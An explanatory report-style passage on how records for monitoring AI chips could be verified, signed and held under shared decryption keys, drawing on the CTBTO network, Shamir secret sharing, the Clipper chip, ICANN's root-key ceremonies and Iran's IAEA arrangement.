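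The data centre helps member states judge events. It screens out those that look natural or like ordinary industrial blasts, and shows numerically how well each event meets its screening criteria. One criterion compares seismic waves that travel through the body of the earth with those that travel along its surface, because an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong body waves. A government that prefers other criteria can ask the centre to apply them to the data automatically, at no charge.

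A suspicious government can ask the state concerned for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can also submit a request for an on-site inspection to the 51-member Executive Council. The secretariat never has to accuse anyone, so sceptical governments don't have to rely on conclusions they cannot check, as they do with the IAEA. The drawback is that nobody has a duty to reach a conclusion, so an ally of the suspected state can look at the same seismic traces and say nothing.

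The CTBTO's confidentiality duties resemble the IAEA's, but the treaty also binds the member states that receive the CTBTO's data. They must give special handling to anything they receive in confidence and may use it only in connection with the treaty. Each state may also protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the treaty.

These rules matter most for inspections. An inspection area could cover 1,000 square kilometres, including mines, factories or military land, and a team could work there for 60 days or longer. The protocol's guarantee of open access covers station data and the centre's bulletins, but not inspectors' notes and photographs. Article IV does entitle all members to information from verification, subject to a duty to protect what inspectors learn about civil and military activities. The inspection team normally has at most 40 people, and the protocol bars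 citizens of the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection from joining it. At the example site, such a rule would exclude State B's engineers automatically, whereas the IAEA's procedure would require State A to object to each one.

### Station keys

The test-ban network has to satisfy every member state, not just a host, a rival and an arbiter, as Simmons's seismic station did. If the members all shared one secret key, any of them could forge data. Giving each of the 187 members a separate key for each of the 321 stations would require about 60,000 keys, and every frame of data would need 187 authentication tags. With public-key signatures, each station needs only one private key.

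*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos's 1996 Sandia report, recommended such signatures for the network. It compared authenticating data at different points in the network, or not at all, and recommended authenticating it at all critical stations.

Members also have to know which public key belongs to which station. If someone substituted a different key, forged data would pass every check. Craft's 1997 paper, *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, therefore proposed a system for creating and distributing keys, based on technology similar to what industry already used.

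Today the host country's station operators generate the key pairs. The private key stays inside a tamper-resistant device at the station. The operator sends the public key to the secretariat, which issues a certificate, a signed statement that this key belongs to this station. Data centres fetch the certificates from a shared directory and check them against a list of withdrawn certificates. The agenda for the CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a three-day course in April 2026, covers each of the operator's steps.

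Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe safeguards for letting the host create the keys. They do not name the international monitoring organisation that used them, but the details fit the CTBTO. Observers at the station oversaw the creation of the keys and signed the message containing the public key. At headquarters, a set number of officers had to approve the request before the system would issue a certificate, so no single official could vouch for a false station. Users who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the extra effort, while those who did not understand it tended to find the effort excessive.

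Several governments in that case study wanted a signature standard whose keys could not also encrypt messages, because they worried about exporting encryption technology. Negotiators of an AI agreement should be wary of copying that choice. The standard those governments preferred, like the related one that Sandia lists for the CTBTO's stations, ordinarily uses a fresh random number for every signature, and a device could choose that number to hide a message in the signature, which is called a subliminal channel. The risk is greater for AI monitoring because a sensor beside a chip that is training a frontier model has many more secrets worth smuggling out than a seismic station does.

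Certificates also have to outlast the software that issued them. In April 2026 the CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) invited companies to replace the organization's certificate system, bring existing certificates under the new one and shut down the old one. The CTBTO's archive now covers about 30 years, and a signature on an old record is useful only if someone can still tell whose key produced it.

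A valid signature cannot prove that a sensor measured real ground motion, so Sandia pairs signatures with geophysical analysis. Analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. A host that fed its seismometer a false signal would have to explain why stations in other countries had recorded something different.

### The stations that fell silent in 2019

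On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. The company said the accident involved "isotope power sources", according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019). The explosion was not a nuclear test, but the CTBTO's stations could have detected the radioactive particles it released.

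Lassina Zerbo, who then headed the CTBTO, published a simulation that showed the plume reaching the stations at Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August. The Independent reported that both stations stopped transmitting on 10 August. According to the University of Vienna (2019), the simulation showed the plume reaching Zalesovo, in Siberia, on 13 August. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) adds that two Siberian stations stopped transmitting after that date. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, report that five stations stopped transmitting, rather than four.

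Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", The Moscow Times (2019) reported. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, instead said that Russia sent data from its radiation stations voluntarily, according to Bellona, an environmental organisation. Meduza points out that the Defence Ministry both operated the stations and conducted the missile test. The government had already acknowledged the explosion, but the mix of isotopes in the air might still have helped foreign analysts work out what had exploded.

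Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considers whether so many stations could have failed by chance, which seems unlikely on a rough calculation. Suppose each station is out of service for 15 days a year, the maximum that the CTBTO allows for its noble-gas detectors. If failures are independent, two particular stations will both be down on about 0.17 per cent of days, and four on about three days in a million. Failures in one country may not be independent, however, because some states gather data from several stations at one point before sending them to Vienna, and a fault there could cut off data from all of them. But such a fault would not explain why data stopped arriving from the stations in roughly the order in which the plume was due to reach them. Deliberate withholding is the more likely explanation, though the public evidence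 does not prove it.

The signatures worked as intended throughout. Nobody accused Russia of forging readings, and everyone could see that readings were missing. Zerbo said that by 19 August two other Siberian stations, Peleduy and Bilibino, had resumed operations and were sending the data they had stored during the gap. A host that cannot forge data can therefore still stop sending it, and storing data at the station makes the loss temporary only if the host later chooses to send it.

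Ryabkov's argument would be weaker if the treaty were in force, because Article IV would then oblige members to provide data from their stations. For now, the network depends on separate arrangements with host countries. The CTBTO reports that 50 of the 89 host states have signed such agreements, 42 of which are in force.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher quoted in Dawn, argued that the network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. His argument is convincing for a sizeable underground explosion, whose seismic waves quickly cross borders, but less so for the Nyonoksa plume. In the simulation, the plume first reached a station outside Russia on 18 August, in Ulaanbaatar, ten days after the explosion, when much of the material had probably dispersed or decayed.

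### Equal rights and unequal expertise

The treaty gives all members an equal right of verification, whatever their technical and financial capabilities, but a government without seismologists can do little with raw seismic data. The states with the most analysts benefit most from equal access, and they usually also have their own satellites and seismometers.

The CTBTO tries to narrow the gap with equipment, software and training. It distributes a free package, "NDC in a box", that lets a national data centre receive and analyse the data. In 2022 it launched the National Data Centres for All initiative. By the end of 2025, 17 states had established or revived a national centre with its help and 19 had received equipment. Somalia and Latvia set up centres in 2025, while Djibouti, Eswatini, the Solomon Islands, the Gambia and Yemen received equipment that year.

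A state can also ask the data centre in Vienna for expert help in identifying the source of an event, free of charge within reasonable limits, and can submit its own data with the request. The protocol makes the results available to all members, so the centre cannot secretly help one government against another, and a government cannot use it to investigate a neighbour without the neighbour finding out. A state that relies on the centre's analysis is again trusting the secretariat's judgement, even if it makes the final decision itself.

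If an AI agreement copied this assistance programme, software that helped a small country interpret chip telemetry would also help it study foreign AI companies. State B would still benefit most, because its engineers train similar models and would understand the readings best.

### Why openness is harder for chip data

Members can tolerate the CTBTO's openness because its data mostly describe the earth. Nearly everything a seismic station records comes from earthquakes, mining and other sources unrelated to the host's secrets. By the end of 2025, 22 states had also signed agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings, and scientists use them to study marine life and the climate.

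Nyonoksa was an exception because, for a few days, the stations could have recorded something about a Russian weapon. If Russia did silence them deliberately, it did so the first time that sharing the data threatened its interests. Chip telemetry describes the monitored firm all the time, so State A would always have a motive to withhold it.

Sharing the example site's telemetry would also mean sending far more data. The CTBTO's network carries about 36 gigabytes of data and bulletins a day for the whole world, while the example site alone produces about 190 times as much. The number of recipients is a bigger obstacle than the volume. If each of 187 recipients independently had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaking the data in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 85 per cent. The treaty's rules on special handling might lower each recipient's risk, but nobody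 could readily check whether 187 governments followed them.

Some of the site's records could still go to every member:

| Record | Share with all? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-tree roots | Yes | Only 46 kilobytes a day, and nobody can turn them back into readings |
| Sensor faults and gaps in transmission | Yes | Members need to know when monitoring stopped |
| Location and approximate number of chips | Usually | Satellites can find a site of this size, though a hidden or military site might need an exception |
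| Monthly percentage of chip-hours explained | Yes | Bears directly on compliance and reveals little about any one job |
| Chip telemetry | No | Shows when training runs start, stall and finish |
| Workload log | No | Lets readers calculate the size of each run and may name customers |
| Serial numbers, photographs and floor plans | No | Could expose smuggled chips or help a saboteur |

The percentage would have to be precise. One per cent of the site's chip-hours in March is 744,000, slightly more than a forbidden run of 10^24 operations would need, so rounding to the nearest whole number could hide most of a run. Rounding to a tenth of a per cent could hide much less.

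Sharing the roots with every member state would make them more useful as commitments. If State B alone held them, State A could claim that State B had altered its copy. With 187 copies, neither state could rewrite the record, even if both later agreed to hide a violation. Third countries would also learn immediately if the roots stopped arriving.

However, those countries could not draw their own conclusions from the roots, and enabling members to do so is the main purpose of the CTBTO model. They could check that a record had not changed but could not see what it contained. The published percentage would help only if they trusted whoever had compared the log with the telemetry. An AI agreement would therefore need a smaller group of readers for the confidential records, and the other members would have to accept that group's findings.

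It would also need a stricter rule on outages than the CTBTO's. If the agreement required 98 per cent of the telemetry, the operator would be allowed to lose 2 per cent. At the example site in March, that would leave about 1.5 million chip-hours unobserved, enough for two forbidden runs. Seismic stations abroad can partly make up for one that stops transmitting, but no instrument in another country could recover the missing readings from State A's chips. The site's electricity meter would show that the chips had been running, but inspectors would have to establish what they had been used for.

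## Splitting decryption keys among several parties

A custodian could keep the encrypted readings and logs while several other parties each held a key share, a piece of the decryption key. No single share could decrypt anything. The agreement would set a k-of-n threshold, so opening a record would require the shares of any k of the n holders. State B could then read evidence that State A wanted to keep closed, but only with the help of holders that State B did not control.

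### Shamir's method in small numbers

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's alternative relies on the geometric fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point.

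Suppose the secret is 13 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever deals the shares picks a random slope, here 7, and draws the line 13 + 7*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 31, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 31. Each holder receives one point on the line:

- Holder 1: 13 + 7 = 20
- Holder 2: 13 + 14 = 27
- Holder 3: 13 + 21 = 34, which leaves 3

Holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret without holder 2. The line goes from 20 at holder 1's point to 3 at holder 3's, a change of −17, which equals 14 modulo 31. That change covers two steps, so the slope is 7. The secret is one step back from holder 1's point, at 20 − 7 = 13.

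Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret from its share, 20. If the secret were 5, a slope of 15 would produce that share. If it were 25, a slope of 26 would, because 25 + 26 = 51, which leaves 20 after subtracting 31. Each of the 31 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random from all 31, so every secret remains equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the share does not contain the missing information. Ordinary arithmetic would be less secure, because holder 1 could rule out every secret above 19 if it knew that the slope was positive.

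A higher threshold needs a more complicated curve. For a 3-of-5 rule, the dealer adds a random multiple of *x*², because it takes three points to determine a parabola. A real system would replace 31 with a prime number large enough for a 32-byte key, and each share would be about as long as the key. Shamir notes that a dealer can give an important holder several points so that its consent counts for more.

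### Decrypting without assembling the key

If the holders typed their shares into one computer, that computer would briefly contain the whole key, and whoever controlled it could keep a copy. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder do part of the calculation separately.

It uses the fact that holders 1 and 3 can also find the secret by multiplying their shares by fixed numbers, 17 and 15, and adding the results. This gives 17 × 20 + 15 × 3 = 385, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 31. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part.

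ElGamal encryption, a relative of the signature scheme described earlier, lets them do the same sum without revealing their shares. The public key is *g*^13, where *g* is a public number. To lock something, a sensor picks a random number *r*, computes *R* = *g*^*r*, and multiplies the message by *R*^13, which it can work out from the public key. It stores the product together with *R*. Opening the message then takes three steps:

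1. Holder 1 computes *R*^20 and holder 3 computes *R*^3.
2. A computer raises the first result to the power 17 and the second to the power 15, and multiplies them to get *R*^385.
3. In this small system the powers of *R* repeat every 31 steps, so *R*^385 equals *R*^13. The computer divides the stored product by this number, which leaves the message.

No computer ever holds the number 13. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly work out the share 20 from *R*^20. The result is also useless for other messages, since each has its own *R*. A holder could sabotage the calculation by sending a wrong number, so practical systems make each holder prove that it used its real share.

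If the international agency created the key and dealt the shares, it could keep a copy of the key, and if State A did so, it could hand out false shares. The holders can instead create the key together. Suppose three holders each privately choose a line, and the lines are 4 + 2*x*, 6 + *x* and 3 + 4*x*. Each holder then tells every other holder the value of its line at that holder's position. Holder 1 adds the three lines' values at *x* = 1, which are 6, 7 and 7, to get its share, 20. The three lines add up to 13 + 7*x*, but no holder knows this combined line.

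*REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on the people who hold keys in electronic elections, describes an attack on one published procedure for creating a shared key. If enough holders are dishonest, one of them can announce its public values last and choose them to cancel out everyone else's. The group then adopts a key that this holder alone knows, and the honest holders' checks all pass. The remedy is to make every holder either commit to its values before anyone reveals them or prove that it knows the secret numbers behind them. Rival states would need such a rule, since each would have a reason to go last.

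### Why each record needs its own key

Suppose State B challenges one minute of telemetry from chip 48,213. If a single key encrypted all the March records and the holders released it, State B could read about 214 terabytes when it needed to check only 48,000 bytes. It could also keep the key and use it on any March records it obtained later.

The site should therefore encrypt each batch of records with its own new key, then encrypt that key with the holders' joint public key. When the holders approve a request, they decrypt one batch key, and the rest of the archive stays encrypted. Using one key per chip per day would require 100,000 keys a day, rather than the 144 million needed for one key per chip per minute, and each key would decrypt 69 megabytes of records about a single chip.

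The workload log has far fewer entries, so it can have a separate key for each field. The holders could then decrypt the dates and size of Job 5512 while the customer field, C-114, stayed encrypted.

### Comparing sharing rules at the example site

To compare thresholds, suppose that State A refuses to help and keeps its share safe, while State B uses its own share whenever it can. Each neutral holder has a 10 per cent chance per year of letting State B secretly use its share, and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when State B makes a proper request. Both figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the holders fail independently.

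If State A, State B and one international agency hold shares under a 2-of-3 rule, State B needs one more share and can get it only from the agency. State B therefore reads a record improperly with probability 0.10, and a proper request succeeds with probability 0.90.

Now replace the agency with three separate custodians and require three shares out of five. State B needs two of the three custodians. The chance that it has secretly gained at least two is:

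3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The chance that at least two are available for a proper request is:

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972

The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Holders | Shares required | State B reads improperly | Proper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and one agency | 2 of 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A, B and one agency | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
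| A, B and three custodians | 2 of 5 | 0.271 | 0.999 |
| A, B and three custodians | 3 of 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| A, B and three custodians | 4 of 5 | 0.001 | 0.729 |
| A, B and three custodians | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold normally makes improper reading harder but proper requests less reliable. Moving from one agency to three custodians improves both security and reliability, because one bad or absent custodian no longer decides the outcome. With five custodians and a 3-of-5 rule, the probability of improper reading would be about 0.009, and the probability that a proper request succeeds would be about 0.991.

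Requiring every share for decryption gives State A a veto, which defeats the purpose of splitting the key. It also means that losing one share blocks decryption, even if every party is honest. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main society of academic cryptographers, ran an online election whose results only three trustees together could decrypt. One trustee lost a private key, and the association had to void the election (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). For the rerun it required two out of three trustees.

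If State B stole State A's share, it would need only one custodian's share under the 3-of-5 rule, and its chance of reading the data improperly would rise from 0.028 to 0.271. State A would mainly use its share to rebut a false accusation, and it could usually do that without it, by producing its own originals and letting others check them against the hashes. Leaving State A out and requiring three of the remaining four shares would keep State B's probabilities the same and remove one target for theft. State A might still insist on a share for political reasons, or in case it lost its originals.

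Under the 3-of-5 rule, the three custodians could also open records without either state. The two states could prevent this by splitting the key into two parts and requiring both. Each state would hold a copy of the first part, and the custodians would share the second under a 2-of-3 rule. State B's figures would stay at 0.028 and 0.972.

### When holders fail together

Having three custodians helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose all three run the same software, and State B has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw that exposes them all. If each custodian's total risk is still 10 per cent, its chance of failing separately when State B finds no shared flaw is about 5.3 per cent. State B then gains at least two shares with probability 0.058, about twice the earlier figure. If the custodians always failed together, the probability would be 0.10, the same as with a single custodian.

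Absences can also be correlated, since a war, a sanctions dispute or a faulty update could stop two custodians from answering at once. If absences were perfectly correlated, a proper request would succeed only 90 per cent of the time, the same as with one agency.

Evidence from elections suggests that such correlation is common. Benaloh and colleagues find that trustees typically use identical software, rarely understand their role well, and tend to press whichever buttons they are told to. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens held the shares of an election key, using devices with pre-installed software, unlocked by fingerprint. The election administrator kept the devices in its own safes, along with thumb drives containing copies of the keys, so one office had physical control of everything despite the threshold.

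Switzerland's system has more variety. Swiss Post runs four key-holding computers on four different operating systems, so a flaw in one should not expose all four. The teams operating them all appear to work for Swiss Post, although the cantons that organise elections hold further keys. Custodians for an AI agreement would ideally have different employers, governments, hardware and software. Independent software is expensive to write, and both rivals would have to vet each version. The expense would probably be justified, because the shared flaw in the example above does more damage than all the separate failures combined.

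### The Clipper chip

In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but give the police a way to listen. The National Security Agency designed the chip's cipher, which used 80-bit keys, and kept it secret. Each chip had a permanent key. The government planned to split a copy of that key between two escrow agents, who would release their parts to investigators with legal authority.

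Each part was an 80-bit number that revealed nothing about the key until it was combined with the other part. If the designers had cut the key in half instead, either agent could have tried all the possibilities for the missing 40 bits, roughly a trillion, a manageable number for a computer.

The choice of agents was much weaker than the mathematics. The agents were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and an office in the Treasury, so both belonged to the executive branch of the government that wanted to listen. They could check each other's paperwork, and a corrupt official in one office could not act alone. But they offered little protection against a decision by the government as a whole, and foreign buyers had no reason to trust either of them. State A would have the same objection if two agencies of State B held the shares to State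 A's records.

Clipper also shows the drawback of a permanent key. Once investigators had both parts, they could decrypt any recording of that chip's calls, including calls outside the period their warrant covered. Official procedures required them to stop when their authority expired, but the cipher did not prevent them from continuing.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip without the escrow. Each call began with a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key, and the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and investigators could not use the agents' keys to decrypt it.

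State A could cheat in a similar way by encrypting its records with a key other than the one split among the holders. The files would look normal until someone tried to decrypt them. State B would need to test a random sample, perhaps by having the holders decrypt those records in the audit room and comparing the results with the hashes. A record that the holders could not decrypt would count as a failed check.

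Clipper found few buyers outside the government, and the administration had abandoned it by about 1996. Public opposition and the availability of other encryption probably did more to end it than Blaze's discovery. Neither problem would necessarily affect a treaty between two states, which could require the agreed encryption at every declared site.

### The internet's root key

A more successful system protects the internet's address directory, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Software can check the directory's answers through a chain of digital signatures that ends in a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the directory, has held ceremonies to use this key since 2010, normally every three months, at one of two American sites.

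IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the key ceremonies, sets two thresholds in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Any three of seven "crypto officers" can activate the tamper-resistant device that contains the key, and any five of seven recovery holders can rebuild the key that protects the backups. All of them must come from separate organisations outside ICANN. Recovery holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. This rule would be sensible for AI monitoring records too, because a holder might otherwise discover a loss only during a dispute.

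The two thresholds work differently. The recovery holders have real key shares, while the crypto officers have smart cards that switch on a device already containing the whole root key. The cards stay at the site. According to RIPE NCC (2020), each one is kept in a safe deposit box, and the officer takes home only the mechanical key to that box. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the system relies on safes, witnesses and the officers' presence.

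The day before the ceremony planned for 12 February 2020, workers replacing the locks on the safes found that one safe would not open, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the officers, says a locksmith spent two days drilling into it. The ceremony could take place on 15 February only because three officers, the minimum needed to use the key, were able to stay in California.

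The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later, because officers around the world could not travel to the site. Domain Incite (2020) reported that without another successful ceremony, checks of the directory's signatures would start to fail in July. IANA considered having officers send in their box keys or drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected in a mailing list reply that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model.

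IANA went ahead with the first option. Davies (2020) announced in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* that four officers were sending their credentials securely to four trusted substitutes in the Los Angeles area. The substitutes were ICANN staff (The Register, 2020). The ceremony on 23 April produced signatures for three quarters instead of one (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020), which reduced the need for another meeting during the pandemic. IANA broadcast the ceremony online, so outsiders could see how it used the key.

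The emergency plan kept the directory working, but for one day ICANN's own staff stood in for the outsiders who were supposed to keep ICANN in check. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to drill open the boxes, on film and with signed statements, if officers cannot attend and time is running out. That is reasonable for a public directory, whose failure would affect internet users everywhere, but it would be a serious weakness for AI records because State B could look for a pretext to declare an emergency. The key shares should stay with the holders, in different countries, so that nobody could get enough shares to decrypt the records by breaking into one building.

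### Lost shares and new holders

If IANA lost the root key, it could create and publish a new one, but a new key could not open an archive encrypted with the old one. A 3-of-5 rule allows for the loss of two shares, but after a third loss nobody could use the remaining shares to open the records. When a holder reports a loss, the others should therefore replace the missing share at once, while enough shares remain.

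They can do this without changing the secret or unlocking the archive. In the small example, the holders jointly generate a random line through zero, such as 28*x*, and add its values to their shares. The shares 20, 27 and 3 become 17, 21 and 25. The secret is still 13, but the new shares lie on a different line, 13 + 4*x*. A thief who combined holder 1's old share, 20, with holder 3's new one, 25, would calculate a secret of 2. Benaloh and colleagues explain related procedures that can create a share for a new custodian or exclude an old one.

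Regularly renewing the key shares makes a long-lived archive much more secure. Under the 3-of-5 rule, suppose State B has an independent 10 per cent chance each year of stealing each custodian's share. If the shares never change, State B can collect them over time, and has a 72 per cent chance of holding at least two after ten years. If the custodians renew their shares every year and destroy the old ones, State B must steal two in the same year. Its chance of doing so within ten years is about 25 per cent. That is still uncomfortably high, so the custodians would have to be much harder to compromise than in this example, or renew their shares more often.

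Renewing the shares does not help if a dismissed custodian and enough of its colleagues have kept their old ones, because the secret has not changed and they could still recover it. The agreement could instead replace the joint key itself every year, which would protect new records, and have the holders lock the older batch keys again with the new key. Anyone who had already copied the old locked files could still open them with the old shares.

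### Coercion, collusion and copies

A government can pressure a custodian in its territory through a court order, a threat to the custodian's staff or a change in the law. State B might use pressure to obtain a share, and State A might use it to stop a custodian from responding. Spreading the shares over several countries makes both harder, provided those countries do not all depend on the same rival. If two of the three custodians were in close allies of State B, a 3-of-5 rule could in effect give State B control.

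Keeping each key share in a tamper-resistant device would prevent an employee under threat from copying it. Someone could still force the employee to use the device, but only while the employee had access to it, and the device could record what it decrypted.

Without such a record, three holders could secretly pool their shares and read as many records as they liked, and State A would have no way of knowing. For elections, Benaloh and colleagues propose running the holders' software in secure hardware that signs a list of every decryption it performs and finally certifies that it has erased its share. An observer could then confirm that nobody had decrypted extra votes. A similar system for AI monitoring data would let State A check that each decryption matched an approved request.

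This moves some of the trust from the custodians to the hardware's manufacturer. Benaloh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from processors of this type. The best-known products come from Intel and AMD, both American companies, so China would presumably want some holders to use Chinese devices. Using several suppliers would suit a threshold system well, since a backdoor in one supplier's product would expose only some of the shares.

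State B also needs the encrypted records to use any stolen shares, so storing the records separately from the shares adds another barrier. However, someone has to keep a second copy of the records in case State A destroys the first.

No arrangement of keys can protect a record after it has been lawfully decrypted. If State B's officials receive a readable file, they can copy it. Renewing the key shares or deleting the batch key afterwards does not affect those copies. Using a separate key for each batch limits each decryption to a small part of the archive. To limit copying as well, the agreement would have to control the room and the computer in which the key holders combine their results, and perhaps let State B's officials leave with only the answer to their question.

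### Records that outlive their ciphers

More powerful computers will not weaken Shamir's method, because a single share reveals nothing about the key. They might, however, break the encryption used in the rest of the system, which includes one cipher for the records, another method for the batch keys, and usually encrypted connections for exchanging shares. Someone who broke the cipher on the records could read them without any shares.

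Recent events have made this a practical concern. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The statement does not name the affected algorithms or describe the methods. It says that the weaknesses are mathematical, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

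Changing ciphers protects a company's future messages but not copies that someone else has already made. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). State B could do the same with monitoring records. Disks are cheap, so an intelligence service could easily keep the encrypted files for decades and wait for a way to read them.

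How much this would matter depends on the record. By 2040 the timing of a 2026 training run would probably be of only historical interest. Floor plans might still help a saboteur, and customer names could embarrass a government or expose a secret military programme. These records need stronger encryption than telemetry, or an earlier deletion date.

The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Treaty sensors could easily have this problem, because designers want to seal them so that nobody can alter their software. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and presents the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. But a sensor that can accept a new cipher can also accept a malicious update, so both states would have to examine and sign each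 update before the sensor installed it, or replace the whole device on a fixed schedule.

The ElGamal method above would not be secure against a large quantum computer, so a new archive would naturally start with the post-quantum standards, but threshold decryption complicates this. The leading replacements use mathematical structures called lattices. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) find that existing lattice-based threshold schemes each have at least one drawback, such as very large decryption messages or a security proof that assumes a weaker attacker. NIST is working on standards for threshold cryptography, but Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) note that researchers still define security for such schemes in different ways.

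The site could avoid threshold decryption by splitting each batch key with Shamir's method and encrypting each share with one holder's ordinary post-quantum key. To open a batch, the holders would decrypt their shares and combine them. This would briefly expose the whole batch key, which is acceptable because it opens only that batch. However, the encrypted shares would stay in the archive for years, so a thief who obtained enough of the holders' private keys could open every batch. Holders could reduce this risk by storing their shares offline and renewing them.

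New cryptographic schemes can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data. Neither result affected systems in use. It would be prudent to encrypt records that must stay secret for decades twice, using independent keys and two ciphers that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

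Broken signatures are easier to manage because, as long as the hash method remained sound, a reading forged in 2030 would not match the hash State B received in 2026. If the method began to look weak, the two states could rehash the old records with a newer one while the old hashes were still reliable.

The site could split the most sensitive records themselves instead of encrypting them for storage. Each of the five holders would receive a share as large as the original, and any two who combined their shares would learn nothing, however powerful their computers. The disks for a year of telemetry would cost about $570,000. Couriers would have to carry them, because sending the shares over the internet would mean relying on encryption again. A year of workload logs would probably fit on a memory stick, so a courier could deliver each holder's share at little cost. If the site split each field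 of each entry separately, the holders could still open one field without exposing the rest.

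## Escrow and the rules for opening sealed records

Holders of key shares need to know when to use them. In an escrow arrangement, a custodian holds records or keys and may release them only when agreed conditions are met. If the conditions are vague, one state can argue about them until the evidence no longer matters, and another can use them to browse its rival's archive.

State B might open records through a random audit, which needs no suspicion, or through a challenge, in which it names particular records because it suspects a violation. One possible set of rules for the example site, with invented deadlines, might look like this:

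| Issue | Random audit | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Nobody has to, as audits run every month | State B or the international agency |
| Evidence needed | None | A written reason, which only a panel sees |
| Who decides | A random draw that neither state controls | Three panellists from other countries, two of whom must object to stop it |
| Deadline | Originals in the audit room within 24 hours of the draw | 12 hours for the panel, then 24 hours for State A |
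| Records to open | The chip-minutes drawn and the log entries that cover them | The chips, hours and log fields that State B names |
| Who sees them | Computers only | Computers, and people only if the verdict is in dispute |
| What leaves the room | Pass or fail for each record | The same, plus the hash of any record that fails |
| Destruction | After two years, unless a challenge is open | After the dispute ends |

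The standard of evidence for a challenge is the hardest of these to set. Requiring State B to prove a violation before seeing any records would make the records unnecessary, but requiring no reason at all would let it ask for whatever its intelligence services found most interesting. A panel can test whether State B's suspicion is plausible without revealing its source to State A. A yearly limit on challenges would encourage State B to save them for serious cases. If a challenge proceeds unless the panel stops it, an absent or deadlocked panel cannot block access to a violator's records.

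### Iran's retained recordings

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The United States announced its withdrawal from the deal in 2018. In February 2021, after its parliament passed a new law, Iran told the IAEA it would stop the extra measures on the 23rd.

Two days before that date, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reached a compromise with Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. A 2021 IAEA report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, calls it a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" lasting up to three months. The agency's equipment would keep recording, but the recordings would stay in Iran. Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Extend Inspections of Nuclear Sites* says Iran would hand over the data once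 sanctions were eased. Salehi's organisation said it would erase everything if the sanctions were still in place after three months.

The Arms Control Association reported that the two sides kept the annex listing the monitoring activities secret. Under the arrangement, the agency lost access to video and to data from its enrichment monitors, electronic seals and measuring devices, according to CBS News.

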